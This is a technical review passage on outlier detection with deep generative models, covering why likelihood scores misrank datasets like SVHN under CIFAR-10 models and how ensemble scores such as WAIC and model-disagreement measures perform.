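# Ensemble and Summary-Statistic Outlier Scores for Deep Generative Models

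## Why is the likelihood of a generative model a poor outlier score?

A deep generative model is a neural network that approximates the probability distribution behind a set of examples, usually images. Many such models can compute a density for any input, including inputs that look nothing like the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether a new input came from the training distribution. A natural approach is to flag inputs with low density. Christopher Bishop proposed that rule for neural networks in 1994, and it was well regarded until 2018, when several groups found at about the same time that it can fail badly on ordinary image datasets.

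### The task and how to grade it

A detector receives one unlabelled input at a time and must rely on a model trained only on inliers. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, motivate the one-input rule with an internet service whose anonymous users may each send a single query from their own distribution. They avoid training a classifier on known anomalies because anomalies can be rare, as with medical seizures, or can come from an adversary who has no reason to copy earlier ones.

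The detector computes an outlier score for the input and compares it with a threshold. The usual metric for evaluating a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlying score than a random inlier, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank inliers as more outlying than outliers. The notation A → B means that the model is trained on dataset A and the score must separate held-out A images from B images.

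### Three ways to compute a likelihood

In this literature, "likelihood" means the density or probability of an input under a fixed model, a looser usage than in statistics. Most of the likelihoods in the experiments come from three model families.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a distribution $q(z|x)$ over short codes $z$, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a distribution over images. Its exact likelihood is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound:

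$$\log p(x) \ge -\big(\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]}_{\text{distortion}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))}_{\text{rate}}\big)$$

The distortion is the error in reconstructing the pixels from the code. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the code distribution for this image and the prior $p(z)$ over all codes. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

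A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an image to a code of the same size, $z = f(x)$. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact likelihood:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the latent log-density, normally under a standard Gaussian. The second is the log-determinant, which measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Glow, the flow in most of these experiments, stacks coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of its values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. This makes the layer easy to invert, and its log-determinant is just a sum of log-scales.

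PixelCNN is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each pixel value from those before it in a fixed order. Adding up the log-probabilities of the pixel values also gives an exact log-likelihood: $\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$.

### The reversal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They then scored SVHN (same-sized photographs of house numbers), and each model gave it a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST (thumbnails of clothing) likewise gave a higher likelihood to MNIST (handwritten digits). The averages for Glow are below in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

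| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out inliers | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Outliers (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One constant image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension makes the average log-likelihood of SVHN images about 3,300 bits higher, a factor of roughly $10^{994}$ in density. Histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted upwards, so a few odd images cannot explain the higher average. The gap was present throughout training, so early stopping would not remove it. When Glow is trained on SVHN instead, it assigns CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, as desired.

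Choi and colleagues independently found the same failure, with an AUROC of 0.075 for Glow's likelihood on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. Newer flows still have this problem. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.0256 for ResFlow on the same pair and 0.9967 on the reverse pair. For some pairs, though, the failure depends on the model. On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, the likelihood of Choi and colleagues' VAE reached only 0.423, while Kim and Yoon's ResFlow reached 0.880. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kim and Yoon enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels.

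Glow's likelihood carries information about SVHN even though its AUROC is 0.075, because flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise the AUROC to 0.925. But with the ordinary rule, the same model separates uniform noise perfectly and scores 0.938 on ImageNet32, a set of shrunken web photographs. The reversed rule would miss all the noise. Since the kind of outlier isn't known in advance, the typicality test flags likelihoods that are either unusually high or unusually low.

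A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent log-density and a log-determinant, so the source of the excess can be examined term by term. In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, the latent density behaved mostly as it should, scoring SVHN slightly below CIFAR-10, but the log-determinant was much higher for SVHN and outweighed it. They then trained a version whose coupling layers only shift and never scale, which makes the log-determinant the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, so the log-determinant cannot be the only cause.

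For that constant-volume Glow they could also work out why. Expand $\log p$ to second order around a point $x_0$, and suppose that the training distribution $p^*$ and the outlier distribution $q$ both have their mean there (roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN). The linear terms cancel and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

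where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances. With a Gaussian latent density the curvature is negative, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has less variance in every colour channel: 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, summed over pixels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The sign does not depend on the network's weights. The expansion is crude, as its authors say, but it makes a prediction that holds up. Pulling the pixels of an image towards mid-grey shrinks the variance, and it raised the likelihood of both datasets.

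### Divergence plus entropy

Variance is a stand-in for something more general. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the definition of the KL divergence between an outlier distribution $q$ and the model $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]$$

The first expectation on the right is $-H(q)$, the negative entropy of $q$. Rearranging gives the average log-likelihood of the outliers:

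$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) - H(q)$$

The same identity holds for the training distribution, with $p^*$ in place of $q$. So the outliers score higher on average exactly when

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) + H(q) < \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) + H(p^*)$$

Only the KL terms measure how well the model matches a dataset. Training reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ but cannot change $H(p^*)$, which is a property of the data. If the training images are varied and the outliers are simple, the entropy difference can outweigh a large divergence. House numbers are plainer than photographs of animals, and digits are plainer than clothing, which fits both the failures and the fact that they occur in only one direction. Constant images are the simplest of all, and they had by far the best scores in the table.

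When outliers have a higher average log-likelihood than inliers, and the gap is large relative to its spread, the likelihood misranks nearly every pair of images. Let $Z = \log p(y) - \log p(x)$ for a random outlier $y$ and a random inlier $x$, with mean $\mu > 0$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable falls far from its mean, gives $P(Z > 0) \ge 1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. The likelihood ranks a pair correctly only when $Z < 0$, so its AUROC is at most $\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

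### The Gaussian annulus

Even a model that matches the data distribution exactly can assign its highest density to a region where samples almost never fall. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin. The squared length of a sample is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normals, so it averages 3,072, and the samples lie near radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Practically every sample falls between 53 and 58, in a thin shell called an annulus, far from the mode.

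The reason is that probability is density times volume. Halving the radius from 55.4 raises the density by a factor of about $10^{500}$ but reduces the volume of a thin shell at that radius by a factor of about $10^{924}$, so the inner shell holds far less probability.

Such a region is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) takes the definition from information theory, where a sequence of $N$ inputs is typical if its average negative log-density lies within a small $\epsilon$ of the entropy of the distribution. For one input, this means $|-\log p(x) - H(p)| \le \epsilon$. For the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the condition becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\,|d - \|x\|^2| \le \epsilon$, which describes the annulus. In the paper's example of a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image, that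 image has the highest density, but no sample ever resembles it.

A second Gaussian example connects this to the entropy argument. Let the model $p$ and the true training distribution both be the standard Gaussian, and let the outliers $q$ follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. Outliers then sit near radius 27.7, well inside the shell. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ lowers their average log-likelihood by about 977 nats (units of natural logarithm), but their lower entropy raises it by about 2,129 nats. Their average log-likelihood is therefore 1,152 nats higher than that of inliers, and the Chebyshev bound puts the AUROC of the likelihood below 0.002. The likelihood fails here even though the model has no estimation error, while the radius alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

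### What the explanations disagree about

Researchers disagree about whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN behave like these two Gaussians. Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that they do, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it assigns high density to such images. On this view, the model may be fine, and the mistake is using its density to detect outliers.

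The Gaussian picture does not carry over easily to images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions that the typical set is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components, while keeping the concentration that makes it useful. Choi and colleagues also found that Glow maps CIFAR-10, SVHN and the celebrity faces of CelebA to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54, so even the training data falls short of the theoretical radius of 55.4. They inferred from the reversal that SVHN codes must lie closer to the origin than CIFAR-10 codes. That follows for a constant-volume flow, but not for ordinary Glow, where the log-determinant alone can produce the reversal and where Nalisnick and colleagues saw slightly *lower* latent density for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

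Another explanation is that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level image content. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models capture low-level statistics but not what an image depicts. Later work on flows by Kirichenko and by Schirrmeister, summarised by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, found that these networks learn generic image features, which dominate the likelihood. VAEs show a related weakness. When Choi and colleagues passed MNIST digits through a VAE trained on clothing, the reconstructions were barely recognisable, yet their pixel-by-pixel distortion was close to that of the clothing images. Distortion made up most of the likelihood, so the likelihood hardly reflected how poor the digit reconstructions were.

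*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the problem to errors in the models. It argues that even infinitely many draws from the true CIFAR-10 distribution should not produce a house number, so the true density there should be zero and a model that assigns a high density is wrong. The paper concedes that this assumption can't be tested. Its toy example, with a million equally likely inlier images and 10,000 outliers, shows how small the error can be. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the inliers to the outliers, each outlier gets a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each inlier $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Every outlier then ranks above every inlier, yet the inlier log-likelihood falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same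 effect on the ranking and lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.0001. Such a model would generate excellent samples, and no one would notice the error from its held-out likelihood. The paper also proves that no score can beat chance against every possible outlier distribution, so even a perfect model would not settle which score to use.

The entropy and misestimation accounts are more compatible than they may look. The decomposition of average log-likelihood into divergence and entropy holds for any model. In the toy example, the outliers have a divergence of 4.6 nats and an entropy of 9.2, while the inliers have almost no divergence and an entropy of 13.8, so the outliers' average log-likelihood is slightly higher. A perfect model would have made the outliers' divergence infinite and this reversal impossible. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that with a perfect model and no overlap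 between the datasets, the outliers' average log-likelihood would be minus infinity, which is not what anyone observes. Low entropy therefore explains which outlier datasets score higher than the inliers, but some misestimation is probably needed to explain why their divergence is small enough to allow it, unless the two distributions really do overlap, as in the Gaussian case.

### The entropy account in 2026

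Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by training Glow on CIFAR-10 or CelebA and adding Gaussian noise only to the outliers, the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as their preprocessing suggests, that is two or three grey levels out of 256, so noise that a person could barely see is enough to undo the reversal.

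This is good evidence that the ranking has little to do with what the images depict. It is weaker evidence that entropy alone explains the ranking, since noise also changes the divergence from the model, and their lower bound on the likelihood gap assumes only that the divergence is not negative. One of their experiments suggests that the divergence matters too. With pure noise as the outlier set, a model trained on CelebA behaved much like one trained on SVHN, although they consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's.

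A real detector cannot add noise only to the outliers, because they are not known in advance. Kim and Yoon therefore add more noise to inputs that are less similar to the training images, measuring similarity in the feature space of a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, this raises the AUROC of the ResFlow likelihood from 0.0256 to 0.9915. But the similarity alone reaches 0.9954, and giving the flow only noise of the chosen strength reaches 0.9942. The detection therefore comes from the pretrained classifier, and the flow's likelihood mostly reflects how much noise was added. Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat the similarity score. With a weaker, randomly drawn similarity on SVHN → CIFAR-10, their method scored 0.816 against 0.759 for the similarity alone, but the plain likelihood already reaches 0.997 on that pair.

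The reversal also seems to be largely confined to images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) found it consistently rare across 47 tabular datasets, and attributes this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. The two Gaussians above show how dimension could matter. The likelihood gap between them grows in proportion to the number of dimensions $d$, but the spread grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, so Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound on the AUROC of about $3.8/d$. This bound is about 0.001 at 3,072 dimensions, where the score fails almost completely, but 0.38 for a table with ten columns.

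## How does disagreement between several models become an outlier score?

Training the same network several times on CIFAR-10, with different random starting weights each time, produces several different density models. All of them learn to give high likelihood to the training images, so they should give roughly similar likelihoods to new images of the same kind. Images of house numbers never enter the training loss, so the models may give them different likelihoods. An ensemble score uses this disagreement as a sign that the input is an outlier. The disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters.

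This only works if the models make different errors. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) point out in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* that perfect density models would all agree that an outlier is unlikely. If the likelihood fails because networks misestimate the density of house numbers, an ensemble may reveal this. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN instead behave like the two Gaussians above, exact models would all misrank the outliers in the same way, so they would not disagree. An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. Nalisnick and colleagues found that averaging the likelihoods of several models does not help, which suggests that much of the reversal is a shared error.

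Models may not disagree on data unlike their training data, either. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained five flow-matching models (normalizing flows that turn noise into an image by following a learned velocity field) on CIFAR-10. The variance of the models' log-likelihoods overlapped heavily between CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. They suspect that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow, so improving the models may make their disagreement less useful for detecting outliers.

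### WAIC

The best-known ensemble score combines disagreement with the likelihood itself. Choi and Jang (2018), in *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*, proposed it, and Alexander Alemi joined them for the later version, *WAIC, but Why?*. The score is

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

where the mean and variance run over the networks in the ensemble, usually five. A low value marks an outlier. The first term is the ordinary likelihood score, averaged over networks. The second penalises inputs whose likelihood depends heavily on which network happens to score them.

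The idea is clearest with an adversarial input. Choi and Jang adjusted random noise to raise its likelihood under a single member of the ensemble. The other members don't share that member's quirks, so their likelihoods stay low and the variance across the ensemble is large. Choi and Jang concede that a longer search against the whole ensemble could plausibly find inputs with both high likelihood and low variance.

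Plain noise caused the opposite problem in Choi and Jang's early experiments. A VAE ensemble trained on Fashion-MNIST correctly gave noise a lower average likelihood than clothing, but by at most about 70 nats. The likelihoods varied little between networks for noise and much more for clothing, so the variance penalty lowered the clothing's score below that of the noise. Choi and Jang blamed the similarity of the networks, which differed only in their random seed, and suggested looking for a better way to decorrelate them.

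*Out of distribution detection for intra-operative functional imaging* (2019) writes WAIC with the opposite sign, as variance minus mean, and treats the variance as the main signal. It interprets the mean as a normaliser, because inputs with high likelihood might have a larger variance without any real uncertainty. The change of sign does not affect the ranking once the threshold is reversed. But the normalising interpretation is doubtful, since subtracting the mean removes such an effect only if the variance grows by one unit for each unit of log-likelihood.

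### What Watanabe designed the criterion for

The formula comes from model selection. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, studies a Bayesian model, which has a whole posterior distribution over parameters: how plausible each setting is after seeing the training data. Its predictions average the density over this posterior. For $n$ training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the criterion in the standard Bayesian case is

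$$\mathrm{WAIC}(n) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mathbb{E}_\theta[p(x_i|\theta)] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p(x_i|\theta)]$$

The first term is the training loss, which underestimates the loss on new data because the posterior has already adapted to the training points. The second term estimates the gap between training and test loss. If the likelihood of a training point varies a lot over the posterior, the parameters can adapt more to that point, so its training loss needs a larger correction. Watanabe shows that, averaged over training sets, the sum of the two terms equals the expected test loss up to an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$. The sum also agrees asymptotically with leave-one-out cross-validation. Since it needs only training data, it is useful for choosing between models and setting hyperparameters. Unlike the older Akaike criterion, it remains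 valid for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can describe the same distribution.

Choi and colleagues reverse the sign and apply the expression to one test input. The networks never trained on that input, so there is no training optimism to correct. Watanabe's result also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, but an outlier detector has to decide whether they do. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note this assumption too. The guarantee applies to an average over data, so it doesn't ensure that any single image's score is accurate.

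Even the weight on the variance depends on which loss one starts from. Expanding the logarithm of the averaged density gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(x)] \approx \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

so Watanabe's criterion, with its sign reversed, is approximately the mean minus *half* the variance. Subtracting the full variance corresponds to a different loss, the Gibbs loss, which averages the log-likelihoods of the individual models instead of averaging their densities first.

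The ensemble is also a very rough substitute for a posterior. Watanabe's experiment used 2,000 posterior samples for each training set, for a network with 18 parameters, and he warned that WAIC and cross-validation may differ when the posterior is poorly approximated. Choi and colleagues use only five networks, each with far more parameters. WAIC is therefore a heuristic when used as an outlier score, and whether it works has to be tested experimentally.

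*Resultant* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing WAIC with the log-likelihood of one randomly chosen member of the ensemble. If the ensemble were very large and that member's log-likelihood equalled the ensemble mean, the two scores would differ only by the variance term, which should help. But nobody knows in advance how the log-likelihood of one randomly initialised network relates to the mean, so WAIC isn't generally guaranteed to do better than a single model.

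### The score depends on the unit

WAIC subtracts the variance of the log-likelihoods from their mean, although the two have different units. If the mean is in nats, the variance is in nats squared. The following numbers are made up for illustration, but the means are close to those of Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier, in nats | −7,200 | 10 | −7,300 |
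| Outlier, in nats | −5,000 | 60 | −8,600 |
| Inlier, in bits per dimension | −3.3813 | 0.0047 | −3.3813 |
| Outlier, in bits per dimension | −2.3481 | 0.0282 | −2.3489 |

In nats, the outlier has the higher likelihood, but its variance of 3,600 outweighs the difference, so WAIC flags it. The lower half of the table applies the formula to log-likelihoods in bits per dimension, which are the values in nats divided by $3{,}072 \times \ln 2 \approx 2{,}129$. This divides the variances by about 4.5 million, so they become negligible and WAIC misses the outlier, even though the models and images are the same.

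In general, multiplying every log-likelihood by a constant $c > 0$ turns the score into

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - c^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] = c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - c\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]\big)$$

The factor in front doesn't affect the ranking, so the choice of unit in effect sets the weight on the variance. In the example, WAIC flags the outlier only if that weight is above 0.63. Watanabe's derivation uses natural logarithms, so nats are the principled choice, but the half-variance version would still miss this outlier, because it scores the outlier at −6,800 and the inlier at −7,250. Many generative-model libraries report bits per dimension, so anyone who reimplements WAIC needs to check the unit. Published formulas also need checking. *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and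 Zarras, 2022) prints WAIC with likelihoods in place of log-likelihoods. This is probably a misprint, since the variance term would be negligible for likelihoods near $e^{-7200}$.

Five networks also give a noisy estimate of the variance. If the outlier's five log-likelihoods are independent draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 60, their sample variance falls below 2,300 about 37% of the time, and the outlier then scores better than the inlier's −7,300. Because the same five networks score every image, a set that underestimates the variance for one outlier could do so for many similar ones.

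### WAIC inside the Gaussian annulus

Choi and colleagues also examined WAIC on a Gaussian toy model. They created the ensemble with the jackknife, which refits the model with one data point left out each time. WAIC was highest at the origin and fell steadily with distance, so it should not detect outliers that lie closer to the origin than the annulus containing the samples.

A simplified version shows why. Let the model be a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and an unknown mean. After $n$ training points that average to zero, and with a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is a Gaussian around the origin with variance $1/n$ in each direction. At distance $r$ from the origin,

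$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 + \text{const}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] = \frac{r^2}{n} + \frac{d}{2n^2}$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = -\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) r^2 + \text{const}$$

The variance makes the problem slightly worse here, because the models' log-densities differ least at the origin. The density is flat near its peak, so a small shift of the peak hardly changes the log-density there but changes it more on the slopes. If the overall scale of the Gaussian is also unknown, the variance becomes approximately $(r^4 + d^2)/(2nd)$, which is still smallest at the origin.

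Choi and colleagues were therefore surprised when WAIC separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 in their experiments, and they wrote that it "shouldnt work". They hypothesized that SVHN differs so much from CIFAR-10 that its likelihood is very sensitive to a network's starting weights and architecture. If they are right, the result depends on how neural networks extrapolate, which the Gaussian model doesn't capture, so it might not carry over to other kinds of model.

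### Scores that ignore the average likelihood

If the likelihood is the unreliable part, an obvious alternative is to drop it and keep only the disagreement. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato turn the likelihoods from $M$ models into weights that sum to 1, and define

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^M w_m^2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{p(x|\theta_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^M p(x|\theta_j)}$$

When all models give $x$ the same likelihood, each weight is $1/M$ and $D = M$. When one model gives $x$ a much higher likelihood than the others, its weight and $D$ are both close to 1. Although $D$ is called a disagreement score, high values mean agreement, so the detector flags low values. Doubling the likelihood under every model leaves the weights unchanged, so a high average likelihood no longer keeps an outlier from being flagged. The weights are computed from the densities, so they are the same whether the log-likelihoods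 are reported in nats or bits.

The score has an information-theoretic interpretation. Suppose that $x$ joined the training set. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each model would change in proportion to the likelihood it gives $x$:

$$p(\theta|\mathcal{D} \cup \{x\}) = \frac{p(x|\theta)}{p(x|\mathcal{D})}\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. If the $M$ models are samples from the old posterior, the $w_m$ are the weights they would need to represent the new one. $D$ is then the effective sample size, a standard measure of how many samples remain useful after reweighting. An input that resembles the training data adds little information, so the weights stay nearly equal. An unfamiliar input would shift the posterior towards the few models that happen to explain it. Active learning uses the same quantity for another purpose, to choose which new example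 would teach a model the most.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also prove a link to the KL divergence between the old and new posteriors. With a small lower limit on the weights, the inputs that maximise $D$ are those that minimise the divergence, and vice versa. This result covers only the extremes, and the two measures can rank other inputs differently. With three models, the weights (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) give $D = 2.00$ and a divergence of 1.67 nats, while (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) gives $D = 1.87$ and a divergence of 0.29 nats. The second input is therefore more outlying by $D$, but the first is more outlying by the divergence.

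$D$ is limited in practice because it saturates. In the made-up example above, even the inlier's log-likelihoods had a standard deviation of 10 nats. The best two of five such models would typically differ by about 7 nats, or a factor of roughly 1,000 in likelihood, so $D$ would be close to 1 for both the inlier and the outlier. With a standard deviation of 1 nat, $D$ would be around 3. The score is therefore most useful when models agree about inliers to within about a nat.

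Glazunov and Zarras add two scores. One is the entropy of the same weights, $-\sum_m w_m \log w_m$, which runs from 0 when one model dominates to $\log M$ when all agree. Like $D$, it is low for outliers, but it is less sensitive to the largest weight. The other is the sample standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, which is high for outliers:

$$\Sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^M \left(\log p(x|\theta_m) - \overline{\log p(x|\theta)}\right)^2}$$

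This score is essentially WAIC's second term alone. It doesn't saturate, and changing the unit multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The outlier in the example has six times the standard deviation of the inlier in either unit.

They argue for dropping the mean because likelihoods can vary much more between images than between models. On a varied dataset such as Fashion-MNIST, some ordinary images have far higher likelihoods than others, and these differences can outweigh the ensemble variance in WAIC. Without the mean, however, the score misses any outlier to which all the models give similar likelihoods, even if those likelihoods are extremely low. This could happen with the noise images that troubled Choi and Jang, which the plain likelihood detects easily.

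### Disagreement between GAN discriminators

The same approach can work for models that have no likelihood. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from the training data. The discriminator's output is an unreliable outlier score because the discriminator has only learned to separate the training images from one generator's images. Its output for an input that resembles neither is more or less arbitrary.

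Choi and Jang illustrated this by independently training four GANs on data from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Each discriminator learned a different boundary, and none of the boundaries enclosed the data. The variance of the four discriminators' outputs was more useful than any single discriminator, because it was low around the data and higher elsewhere. The discriminators differ because each training run produces a different generator, so each discriminator learns to reject different generated samples.

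For images, they used Wasserstein GANs, whose discriminators output an unbounded number instead of a probability. After the main training, they froze each generator and trained its discriminator for another 4,000 steps so that the discriminator would settle on a boundary. The outlier score is the variance of the outputs across discriminators. The Wasserstein loss depends only on the difference between a discriminator's average outputs on real and generated images, so adding a constant to all its outputs doesn't change the loss. But it can change how the ensemble variance ranks inputs. Log-likelihoods can't be shifted this way, because a density must integrate to 1.

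### How to obtain the models, and what they cost

Training each network from scratch is the simplest method, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring by the number of networks. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one GPU to train each flow-matching model and about six minutes to compute likelihoods for 1,000 images. Their main experiments, with one model for each of three datasets, took around 100 hours. Adding four more models per dataset to compute WAIC took another 400 hours.

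Bayesian VAEs avoid most of the repeated training by approximating the posterior over the network's weights and drawing many models from it. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which updates the weights with momentum and added noise so that the weights it visits are, ideally, samples from the posterior. They discard the first pass through the training data and save one model after every later pass. A single run therefore yields an ensemble, though models saved one pass apart may be quite similar.

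One variant has a single encoder and samples only the decoder, while the other samples both. Sampling the encoder matters because the likelihood estimate averages over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for the image. A single encoder can assign high probability to the wrong codes for an outlier, and the same mistake would then affect every decoder's estimate. Sampling both did slightly better when the outliers came from a different dataset, and slightly worse when they were held-out classes of clothing.

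Glazunov and Zarras sample only the decoder and compare SGHMC with Bayes by Backprop and SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian). Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference, learns a mean and a standard deviation for every decoder weight, and each draw from these Gaussians is a new decoder. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. It adds almost nothing to the training time of a plain VAE, whereas Bayes by Backprop takes up to five times as long and SGHMC falls in between. So even Bayes by Backprop takes less total training time than an independent ensemble of more than five networks.

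Scoring still takes a lot of computation, because Glazunov and Zarras draw 200 models and each one has to estimate the likelihood of every new image. They also found a trade-off between training computation and detection, with SWAG giving the weakest results on their two new scores. A plausible reason is that SWAG's samples all come from near a single solution, where the networks are likely to make the same errors.

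## Do the reported gains from ensembles hold up?

WAIC's most striking result has not held up. Choi and colleagues reported that it raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images with models trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.075 to 1.00. In two later papers, researchers trained their own Glow ensembles and found that WAIC still failed to flag SVHN images. WAIC's smaller gains on other dataset pairs depend heavily on the underlying model. Scores that use only the disagreement between ensemble members have done better, though mainly against weak baselines and in tests by the people who proposed them.

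### The original experiments

Choi and colleagues trained five networks per dataset, each on the full training set but from different random starting weights. For CIFAR-10 they used Glow with Tensor2Tensor's default settings, trained for 200,000 steps. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they used convolutional VAEs, trained for 5,000 steps, and estimated each likelihood from 16 sampled codes. The outliers were other image datasets, two kinds of random noise, mirrored and upside-down inliers and, for the VAEs, adversarial inputs.

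In these 23 tests, WAIC had a higher AUROC than the likelihood of a single network 13 times, the same AUROC 8 times and a slightly lower one twice. Besides the SVHN result, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.997 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA and from 0.423 to 0.766 on Fashion-MNIST → MNIST. But the AUROC stayed at chance on flipped CIFAR-10 images. This is expected for mirrored photographs, which look like any others, but an upside-down horse is clearly unusual. On the upside-down images, WAIC reached only 0.504, while ODIN, a score computed from a classifier trained with labels, reached 0.842.

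With VAEs, the right part of a single network's output often worked as well as the ensemble. On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, the rate term of one VAE (the divergence between its code distribution and the prior) had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.766 for WAIC. Both WAIC and the rate detected all the adversarial inputs, which the likelihood failed to detect (its AUROC was 0.001 for the Fashion-MNIST model). WAIC was better than the rate on upside-down clothing (0.740 against 0.586) and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts (0.987 against 0.928).

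Choi and colleagues also changed the Fashion-MNIST model after both the likelihood and WAIC did poorly on every outlier dataset in their early experiments. They reduced the weight of the rate term in the training objective to a tenth, which makes the VAE reconstruct images more faithfully, and reported that this fixed the problem. In real use, no outliers are available in advance to reveal such a failure, so the Fashion-MNIST results are probably somewhat optimistic.

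### Credit-card fraud and GANs

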